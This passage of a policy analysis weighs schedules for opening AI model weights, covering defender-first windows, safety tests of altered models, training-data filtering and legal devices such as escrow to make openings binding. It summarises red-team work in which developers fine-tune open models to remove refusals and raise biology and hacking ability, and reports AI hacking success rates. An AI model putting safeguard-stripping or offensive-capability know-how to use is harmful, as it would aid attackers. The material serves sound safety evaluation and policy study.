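Commey's baseline discount rate is 0.35 a year. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is also 0.35, and opening is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, opening is better only if they would find one in less than about eight and a half months on average. If θ is 1 or more, for instance because opportunistic attackers would do enormous damage, opening is never better. If θ is zero or less, opening is better even when adversaries have no other route.

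*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about software flaws. A company that releases a repair also reveals the flaw, and users who find the repair troublesome may not install it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort, because secrecy is then worth less.

However, the threshold assumes that s rises while everything else, including λ_D, stays constant. The event most likely to raise s is the release of a comparable open model, which excluded defenders and opportunistic attackers could download as well as adversaries. Opening the original would then matter less to all three groups. Commey acknowledges that the analysis rules out shocks that affect several groups together. The threshold therefore applies better to theft and secret development, which help only adversaries.

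### Comparing four policies

Commey also compares four complete policies by the benefits of access minus the harms. Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's servers or restricts its use in some other way. A defender-first window gives defenders access before the public release. The other two policies release the weights immediately: safeguarded open weights keep the model's refusals in place, and minimally restricted open weights have few of them.

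In the safeguarded version, Commey assumes that capable adversaries strip out the refusals. The refusals are still useful if they deter casual wrongdoers, who may not bother to find an altered copy. In the baseline case, Commey assumes they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%.

With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. But the calculation allowed no window longer than two years, and the 1.72 result partly reflects that limit. The race between defenders and attackers explains little of the window's length, since the defenders' chance of winning reaches nine tenths of its maximum after eight months. Most of the remaining delay improves the score by postponing misuse and the irreversible harm of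 publication, because at a discount rate of 0.35, a harm two years away counts half as much as the same harm today.

Commey then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations across those ranges, so the shares reflect the chosen ranges and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

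The shares depend heavily on the ranges used. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights. Within the original ranges, it ranked first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wider access increased. Substitution speed had a smaller effect, with its share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. So two people could agree about how soon adversaries will find substitutes and still disagree about opening because they hold different views on opportunistic misuse or the benefits of access.

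The comparison is useful as a list of things to measure before a release. A developer that proposes a delay should be able to estimate how long particular adversaries and defenders would take to find a substitute, and how soon the selected defenders will have protection in place. Commey recommends tying the length of the delay to concrete progress, such as tested repairs and the number of assets they protect.

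### The case for early access

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a 24-week window by a different method, a game with three players. A laboratory chooses whether to release its new AI model to the defender first, to the defender and the attacker at once, or to neither. If the defender gets it first, the laboratory also decides how long the attacker must wait. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds.

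The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users install gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or work back to the flaw from the repair once it ships. Each player attempts one step a week, and the probability of success depends on the player's AI model. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, so that both players always make their best move. They then choose the window that gives the highest welfare after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

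The probabilities came from a panel of five versions of GPT-5.1, each assigned the role of a different security expert. The panel used test results to estimate how often an AI model would succeed at each step. For Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 22%, writing an attack at 14%, writing a repair at 24% and testing the repair at 29%. For Mythos Preview, the estimates were 31%, 26%, 31% and 37%.

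A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so these estimates show how long each side can expect to work on a single flaw. They exclude attacks that start from a repair.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a repair after | Attacker has a working attack after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both have Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
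| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving the better model to both sides speeds up both, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. The defender gets ahead only by having the model first. The main argument of *The Oracle's Gambit* is that defenders benefit far more from the gap between the two sides' abilities than from the level they share. In the full game with two flaws, a 24-week window reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release, from 0.34 to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random, early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which pair of models they compared.

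The argument for giving defenders a head start is convincing, but the case for 24 weeks is much less convincing. With one flaw instead of two, the best window for the same release was 12 weeks. The length also depends on the penalty assigned to delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data for this penalty and chose a value at which an intermediate window comes out best. One language model also played all five expert roles, so the experts are likely to share the same mistakes, and the trials probably understate the uncertainty.

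A bigger problem is that *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes the attacker can't find a substitute for the new model. The attacker stays one generation behind until the laboratory releases it, which in Commey's terms means that s is zero. For a 24-week window with m = 2.5, Commey's formula gives the defenders a 68% chance of finishing first if s is zero, but only 46% if s is 2.4. *The Oracle's Gambit* therefore makes long windows look better than they are.

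Very short delays also give the defender little chance of finishing. Thirty days allows about four rounds, and the defender has four steps, so it must succeed at every step on the first attempt. With Mythos Preview, the chance of that is 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.37, or under 4%, compared with 18% under Commey's constant rate.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw after its repair ships, because they can compare the new software with the old to find what changed. In one version of the game with two flaws and slow installation, this method accounted for up to 54% of the attacker's preparation. Landolt and colleagues assume that every user has installed a repair after nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days. Many users take longer than the average, so the real exposure would last more than nine weeks. If the delay ended on the day the repairs shipped, attackers could use both the published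 repair and the published model against users who had not yet installed the repairs.

### Whether waiting makes models worse

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that compulsory waiting periods backfire. Qi considers two firms developing competing AI models, whose quality improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm that releases first wins the larger share of the market, so both release earlier than would be best for society. A regulator requires each firm to wait a fixed period between announcing a finished model and releasing it. Development stops at the announcement, much as a drug company can't change a drug while the regulator reviews it.

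Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the full length of the waiting period. They would release on the same date as before, but with a less finished model. In one numerical example, firms release at time 0.38 without a rule, when quality is about 32% of the maximum. A waiting period half that long moves the announcement to 0.19, when quality is 17%.

The conclusion doesn't follow from Qi's payoffs. A waiting period delays income equally for the firm that announces first and the firm that announces second, so it multiplies both payoffs by the same discount factor and doesn't change whether a firm prefers to go first. The firms should still announce at 0.38 and then release the same model later. Qi gets the earlier announcement by fixing the release date at 0.38 and subtracting the waiting period, but nothing in the game fixes that date. Firms might rush for reasons outside the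 game, such as a foreign rival that doesn't have to wait.

The assumption that development stops during a delay is also a poor fit with recent practice. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and in May was still developing the safeguards it wanted before a general release of models in that class. By November, it was using other Mythos-class models to look for flaws. Qi accepts that the result reverses if firms can keep improving a model while they wait, because the public then gets a better model, though later.

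Qi's measure of quality is also a problem, because in the game a better model always does less harm and a perfect one does none. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but a model like Heron becomes more dangerous as it gets better at breaking into water utilities.

Qi assumes that firms earn nothing until the waiting period ends, but most release schedules would also put the delay after commercial access begins. A developer that offers hosted access in month 3 and opens the weights in month 12 can compete for customers during the nine months in between, so it has little reason to rush the model out earlier. The concern about rushing applies more to a long defender-first window before any commercial launch. Even there, Qi finds value in releasing a model narrowly at first, because the developer can learn about its risks and withdraw it. Developers are more tempted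 to cut those stages short when the reward for being first is larger.

Qi prefers a minimum standard that a model must meet before release, which would let firms keep working on it until it is ready. A release schedule can use both, with a standard for each stage and a deadline for the decision. But if the schedule forbids all changes to the version chosen for publication, it creates the freeze that Qi warns about, and the public would eventually download a model with faults that the developer already knew how to fix. The developer should be free to make safety repairs during the wait, provided that testers retest the repaired version before its weights are released.

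## Testing whether weights are safe to open

Any schedule that makes opening depend on safety needs a test of what a determined user could do with the model after altering it. Before a launch, developers usually test a model by sending it dangerous requests and counting how often it refuses. That is useful for a hosted model, but it is the wrong test for opening the weights, because people who download them can remove the refusals.

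The two measurements can give opposite results. OpenAI's gpt-oss, published with open weights in 2025, scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version OpenAI trained to answer and to know more biology beat human experts, whose score OpenAI puts at about 20%.

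### Marginal and absolute risk

Testers then need a baseline for the altered model, and the marginal risk they find depends on what they count as already available. Suppose an altered model completes 40% of a set of attack tasks. If another downloadable model already completes 38%, opening the new one adds little. Now suppose the best downloadable model completes 10% and only a hosted one reaches 38%. Testers will find a small marginal risk if they think attackers can easily get around the hosted model's filters, and a large one if they trust those filters.

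Marginal risk also works badly when every developer relies on it. If each of ten releases is three points better than the last, all ten may pass, even though together they improve the best model anyone can download by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to also consider absolute risk, which is whether the altered model is too dangerous regardless of what else is available. The "Limited" cyber rating in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the problem with marginal risk. It means that the model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and adds no material threat relative to comparable open-weight models. A model could earn this rating by being no worse than its rivals, even if they were very dangerous.

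Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked about both kinds of risk: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to a "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI, 2025).

### Four release tiers

Özcan and colleagues would use test results to choose between several kinds of release, so a model that fails the test for open weights might still be available to some researchers.

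| Tier | What people get | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | The model is low-risk under a credible standard |
| Vetted download | Credentialed researchers can download the weights | The model exceeds a safety threshold but has a clear scientific benefit, and the recipients can protect it |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model but never hold the weights | The environment keeps the weights in |
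| No release | Nothing | Nobody can show that a release would be safe |

Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Their proposal contains no scores or separate lists of evidence for the tiers. They point to the "safety case", which combines a precise claim about a system, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. For Heron, the claim might be that nobody with less than $5 million could use it to break into a fully repaired water utility. The evidence would be the results of attempted break-ins using altered copies of Heron, and the argument would have to include reasons why real attackers wouldn't find a better method.

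Vetted download is the riskiest of the restricted tiers, because one leaked copy turns it into an open release. A sandbox would suit many researchers nearly as well and expose much less.

Without shared thresholds, developers reach very different decisions about similar models. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher on general benchmarks and had few restrictions. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been safer than its scores suggest, but outsiders had little evidence to judge by. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results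 for 31. Only nine of those releases had results available by launch, though the companies may have run other tests privately.

### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They made one version that refused almost nothing, trained another on biology problems with a web browser, and trained a third on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They saved the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

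OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below "High". In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

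The hacking version barely improved on the original and stayed below o3. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to tolerate that many failures, but those failures would probably expose an attacker on a live network.

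OpenAI concluded that the altered model was below "High" and that the release added little risk. The researchers did not alter the rival open models they used for comparison. This understated what an attacker could do with those models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them, so the test was stricter. But the test was also more lenient in other ways, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody combined gpt-oss with other models. OpenAI also decided whether its own model had passed. Still, the test was a much better basis for opening weights than a count of refusals.

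### Keeping dangerous material out of training

A developer whose model fails a test would like to delete the dangerous ability and test again. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a search for a method that could do this after training, once a test had flagged the problem. The method also had to resist tampering and leave useful related skills intact. In experiments with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous abilities, no method met all three requirements. A developer whose model fails late in a schedule may therefore have to repeat much of the training.

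Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested models trained without material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't give them the knowledge either.

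Two other experiments used medical knowledge as a stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the most thorough filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as a leading method of removing knowledge after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed the knowledge during training. Recovering it then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone.

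These are large improvements, but the medical experiments used models with 1.8 billion weights or fewer, and Kimi K3 has over 1,500 times as many. In the token-level experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to the computing power used in their original training, to recover the knowledge. The attacker in OpenAI's test could also train on far more than 300 million tokens. Light filtering may have almost no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut.

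A developer also can't prove that a model is safe by showing what was left out of its training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that a model can contain no information from a harmful dataset and still have related knowledge that makes the dataset easy to learn. Testers should therefore measure how much effort it takes to restore the harmful ability, ideally by comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

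That comparison was missing for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Later researchers improved some of its dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those viruses, but nobody knew how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap with a series of protein models trained with different amounts of filtering, so researchers can measure how much effort it takes to recover the lost abilities.

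### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data

Moonshot made a similar comparison with a much larger model. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

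Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The other figures here come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

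| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57 points, and the filter lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. That fraction slightly understates the filter's effect, since the filter doubled the share of flaws the model failed to exploit, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still exploited 81% of the flaws, which is very high for a model that anyone can download. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so the filter couldn't remove what K3 had already learned, and a good programmer needs many of the same skills as a hacker. The comparison also doesn't show how much it would cost a user to train the missing skills back in.

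Moonshot's rule is that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it defends releasing K3.1 Pro on the grounds that the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Outsiders couldn't check this when Moonshot announced the model. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was at the closed frontier in June, and Anthropic has since built a stronger model, so Moonshot's claim looks about right.

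The same results are alarming in absolute terms. On one simulated company network with antivirus protection, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and neither could complete the attack on the hardest network. But K3.1 Pro refused no requests, and the testers didn't have to alter it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

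### Why a pass can go out of date

The main objection to all these tests is that they measure a model's capabilities at one point in time, while the weights stay public forever once released. Wallace and colleagues admit that better tools, more training data or a second model working alongside gpt-oss could make it more capable than their test showed.

Kimi K3 shows how quickly a safety verdict can become outdated. British and American government testers examined it in July for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they asked K3 to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and that it failed to run its own code in any of them. The strongest comparison models succeeded with an average of 20. Forkast reports that K3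 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi blog describes as K3 with much more of the later stages of training. K3's weights were already public, so in principle someone else could have done the same. Few outsiders have Moonshot's data and computing power, but a government might. A test limited to modest fine-tuning would have missed most of the danger.

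It makes more sense to build a safety margin into the test attack than into the passing score. Requiring a model to score ten or twenty points below the danger line would have been useless for K3, whose successor scored almost 48 points more. The testers could instead, for example, get ten times the budget they expect a real attacker to have and use the best hosted model to help with the attack. This would be expensive, but a developer that can train a frontier model can afford it.

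Developers can also wait until a model is behind the frontier before opening it, as Moonshot does. This gives them months of experience with similar hosted models, including how people misuse them, and lets them repeat the test with newer tools just before opening. But although Moonshot roughly kept to its rule, by November anyone could download a model with hacking ability that had been at the frontier in June. Developers who wait therefore also need an absolute limit on the capabilities they release.

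Releasing a smaller model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, can reveal abilities that testers missed. But this would have given little warning about K3.1 Pro, which is about as large as K3 but more dangerous because of its training.

A schedule should also give each pass an expiry date. A model that passes in March should be tested again before its weights open in September.

### What testers can measure today

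Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to test because an attack either works or fails, and testers can repeat it hundreds of times and work out the cost. But simulated networks are simpler than a large company's real one. Most tests also use known flaws, so they are a weaker measure of how well a model finds new ones.

Biology is harder to test, because nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Testers use harmless substitutes. For one gpt-oss test, experts wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that weren't available online and introduced errors into them, and 12 scientists with doctorates answered the same questions as the models. A model that does badly on such a test probably can't guide a novice through the real work, but one that does well may not be able to either, since knowing why an experiment failed is different from getting a beginner to repeat it successfully.

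Testers can also measure how much an attacker would have to spend to undo a safeguard, but only for the methods they know. *Deep Ignorance* found that one type of attack worked surprisingly well against models that resisted the others. Any published figure is therefore an upper limit, and a better method could lower it at any time.

Testers have no good way to measure what a model will do in combination with tools that don't exist yet. They can also learn little about loss of control, since a model that behaves well in its developer's tests may behave differently after a stranger retrains it. The harm from scams and deepfakes depends on how many people use a model and how easily those users fool others, which laboratory tests can't measure. For these dangers, a schedule has to state in advance whether the weights open or stay closed when the evidence is inconclusive. Otherwise the developer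 will choose whichever answer suits it.

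## Making a promised opening binding

Even if a model passes every test, its developer isn't obliged to publish it. A promise to open a model later can win support from researchers, customers and regulators at launch. By the opening date, the developer has already had most of the benefit of that support but has yet to face the drawbacks of publishing. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which even someone who made a promise sincerely may later prefer to break it.

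Suppose Heron earns $40 million a month when its opening date arrives, and publishing the weights would halve that because other companies could host the model more cheaply. Each month of delay is then worth $20 million to the developer. Publication can also reveal methods to rivals and may bring lawsuits. AI Frontiers notes that California, New York and several other US states have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for what others do with their models. Hosted access makes that liability easier to manage.

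In Qi's game, open release earns no direct revenue, but it can still benefit a firm that is behind, because free alternatives weaken the leader's hold on customers. A firm may therefore promise openness while it trails and lose its reason to keep the promise once it catches up.

But some delays are justified. If testers discover in month 11 that Heron can attack a second kind of utility, the developer should postpone the opening. Any binding arrangement needs an exception for danger, and someone other than the developer should decide when it applies.

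### The record of voluntary promises

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has made several promises to open its Grok models. Musk made the first on 11 March 2024, and xAI put the weights online within a week (The Verge, *xAI open sources Grok*). In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, which it described as its best model of the previous year, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow within about six months (Jiang, *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*).

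Even the Grok 2.5 release had limits. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free research use but restricts commercial use and forbids using the model to train other large models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* reports that xAI published only the finished model, without the training code or the base weights from before its final training.

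The six months for opening Grok 3 ran out in February 2026. That month somebody asked Musk whether xAI would open the model, and he answered "Yes". This only repeated the earlier pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated it as fulfilling the pledge. At the end of April, a lawyer for OpenAI asked Musk in court whether xAI had opened its advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," he said, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. In September the company, now named SpaceXAI, still offered Grok-1 but not Grok 3 on its GitHub page. Grok 3 could have been released elsewhere, since the Grok 2.5 weights are on Hugging Face, but it appears to have been more than six months late by then.

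Meta had never set a date for opening its models, so it could change its policy without missing one. It once described open AI as a way to "control our own destiny" and published its Llama models on that basis. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 Meta had delayed its largest model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls, citing "novel safety concerns". The last Llama models came out in April 2025. Outsiders can't tell how far safety or money drove these changes, and a general policy of openness gave them no way to make Meta show its reasons.

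OpenAI kept a promise to publish a strong open model when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. But it launched the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model two days later, so it gave up relatively little by keeping the promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards the company would need before its models reached certain dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and accounts differ on whether the promise was broken or abandoned.

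Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. Governments had acted slowly, and a company could not provide some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

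The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but the same document says the situation had "not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

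A footnote in the earlier policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They think admitting the problem was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't have followed, and they note that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders nonetheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. Their complaint is fair despite the footnote, because Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Anthropic had published three further versions of the policy by 26 May, and whatever those revisions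 changed, a promise that a company can rewrite every month or so doesn't bind it much.

Qi's theory helps explain why these promises were weak. A voluntary commitment changes what firms do only if breaches are visible and punished. With a promised opening, anyone can see that the weights haven't been released, but usually nobody has the right to demand them.

### Four ways to bind a developer

A licence, an escrow agreement, a public contract or a statute could provide that right. They differ most in whether anyone besides the developer has a copy of the weights.

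| Device | Who holds the weights before opening | What releases them | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated licence | The developer, or everyone if it publishes at launch | A date in the licence | The developer, if it has kept the file |
| Escrow | The developer and one or more trustees | A date, or a regulator's certificate | The trustees, a court or a government order |
| Public contract or subsidy | The developer, and the agency if it asked for a copy | A deadline in the contract | The agency, by waiving the condition |
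| Statute | The developer, and a public depository if the law creates one | A deadline in the law | The regulator, a court or the legislature |

The best-known **dated licence** is the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016. A company publishes the source code of each version immediately but restricts its use in live products. An ordinary open-source licence replaces the restrictions on a "change date", no more than four years after that version's release. The company can't postpone the change for a version it has already published, though it can put new versions under different terms. Cockroach Labs, another database company, adopted the licence in 2019 and moved its new versions to a proprietary one in 2024.

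The licence works because users have the code from the start. If Heron's developer did the same with its weights, attackers would also have them from the start and would ignore the licence. If it kept the weights and only promised a licence for month 12, users would then have permission to run the model but not the weights they need to run it. A dated licence can protect a developer's income during a delay, but it can't stop anyone from getting a dangerous model. It therefore suits a release like Grok 2.5, where the weights are already public and the remaining restrictions are commercial.

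If the firm fails, the licence on a published model still changes on schedule, but unpublished weights may disappear. A stolen copy of an unpublished model could become legal to use on the change date if the licence covers the model itself and not just the copies the developer distributes.

**Escrow** deals with the missing file. On launch day, the developer gives a trustee a copy of the weights and the code needed to run them, and the trustee must publish both on the opening date. Business customers have long used similar arrangements so that they can maintain software if its supplier goes out of business. The trustee has to check the deposit, since a developer could hand over a weaker version. The trustee could put the same few thousand questions to the deposited model and the hosted one and compare the answers. The developer should also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated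 from the file, so that anyone can confirm that the weights published in month 12 are the ones deposited at launch.

Escrow creates a second copy that thieves could steal. The developer can encrypt that copy and split the key among five trustees so that any three can rebuild it. If thieves have an independent 5% chance of getting each share, their chance of getting at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% if one trustee holds the whole key. The same calculation applies to trustees who lose their shares or refuse to cooperate, because three of the five would have to fail to block the release. The chances aren't fully independent, since one government could pressure every trustee in its territory, so the trustees should be in different countries. These measures don't protect the copy on the developer's own servers, which is probably easier to steal because it is in constant use.

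Trustees also have to obey the law, and an export-control order like the one that took Mythos 5 offline could stop them from publishing. If testers find a new danger, the agreement should let a named regulator postpone the opening for a limited period and require the regulator to give reasons. The developer should not have this power because it would have an incentive to keep finding dangers.

A promised opening is hardest to make binding when the developer goes bankrupt. The weights may be the most valuable thing a failed developer owns, and creditors can sell them for more if they stay secret. American bankruptcy law also lets a company abandon many contracts it hasn't finished performing. To reduce that risk, the developer should transfer the deposited copy and grant the public licence irrevocably at launch, so that only the trustees have anything left to do. A completed transfer is harder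 to undo than a promise, though creditors might still challenge the arrangement.

**A public contract or subsidy** can make opening a condition of funding. In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked the scientists it funded to put their research papers in a free public archive, and in the first months they deposited fewer than 5% of them. In 2008 the NIH made this a requirement, with a maximum delay of 12 months after publication. By 2012 scientists were complying for about three quarters of papers, and the NIH then started delaying grant payments to those who hadn't complied. Few scientists lose money when a year-old paper becomes free, though, so an AI company would need a bigger incentive.

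The penalty also has to grow with the delay. Suppose an agency holds back $100 million until Heron opens, and the model has ten months of commercial life left. Staying closed is worth $20 million a month, or $200 million in total, so the developer would do better to forfeit the $100 million. A charge of $25 million for each month of delay would exceed the monthly gain from staying closed.

An agency can also fail to enforce its own condition. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, US agencies can force the owner of a federally funded patent to license it to others in certain circumstances, but no agency did so in the law's first four decades. A government may also want to keep a strong model secret, for example to use it for espionage. If the firm goes bankrupt, the agency joins the other creditors unless it already has a copy of the model, and that copy needs the same protection from theft as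 a copy in escrow. A government that owned the model could publish it without this bargaining.

**A statute** is the only one of these devices that binds developers who never agreed to open anything. It would ease the competitive problem that Anthropic described, at least among firms in the same country, because they would all face the same deadline. The Upadhyay proposal for compulsory small analogs is a statute of this kind. If a developer went out of business, the duty to publish could pass to whoever bought the weights, and the law could require developers to deposit a copy in advance so that a buyer couldn't avoid the duty by deleting them. If a stolen copy was already circulating, the regulator could bring the opening forward.

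American developers would probably argue that forced publication takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about a pesticide maker's data, the US Supreme Court held that a government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising confidentiality. The court found no taking where the company had submitted data knowing that the government might disclose them. A law that announces the deadline before a developer launches its model is therefore easier to defend than one that opens models already on sale. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but that takes longer and attracts more attention than editing a company policy.

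### Patents and the Bell decree

Patent law has dealt with delayed opening for centuries. An inventor gets exclusive rights, now generally for 20 years from the application, and in return must publish an explanation that lets other experts make the invention. When the patent expires, anyone may use the invention without the owner's permission, so the owner can't prevent the opening by failing to act.

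A written description isn't enough to disclose some inventions, such as a new strain of bacteria. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, a patent applicant can deposit a living sample with an approved collection, which keeps it for at least 30 years and supplies it to others under the patent rules. Model weights are similar, because most people couldn't reproduce them even from a full account of how they were trained. The treaty is therefore a reasonable precedent for a public depository for weights, although bacteria are much harder to copy than a computer file.

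Owners can still make an opening less useful. In 2014 the drug company Actavis planned to withdraw its Alzheimer's drug Namenda shortly before generic versions arrived and move patients to a newer version with longer patent protection. A US court ordered it to keep selling the old one. A developer could similarly move all its customers to Heron 2 in month 11, and it would probably have a good excuse, since companies often replace AI models.

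The 1956 settlement with the Bell telephone company shows what an effective opening can achieve. The US government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement, a consent decree enforced by a court, required Bell to license its existing patents without royalties to almost anyone who asked and to stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares how often other companies' later patents cited the 7,820 Bell patents involved with how often they cited similar patents from the same years and fields. Citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

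They found no increase within telecommunications, where Bell still dominated the market and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary. Opening Heron might likewise do little for a start-up that sells a rival chatbot if the developer still controls access to customers and computing power. A hospital or a maker of farm machinery would have a better chance of building something new with it.

The decree is weaker evidence for a release schedule than the 17% suggests. Bell's patents were already public documents, so other companies needed only permission to use them. A court that orders a developer to open its weights must also obtain the right file. The decree also covered inventions that Bell had already made, so it can't show whether a company would spend less on its next model if it knew from the start that it would have to give the weights away.

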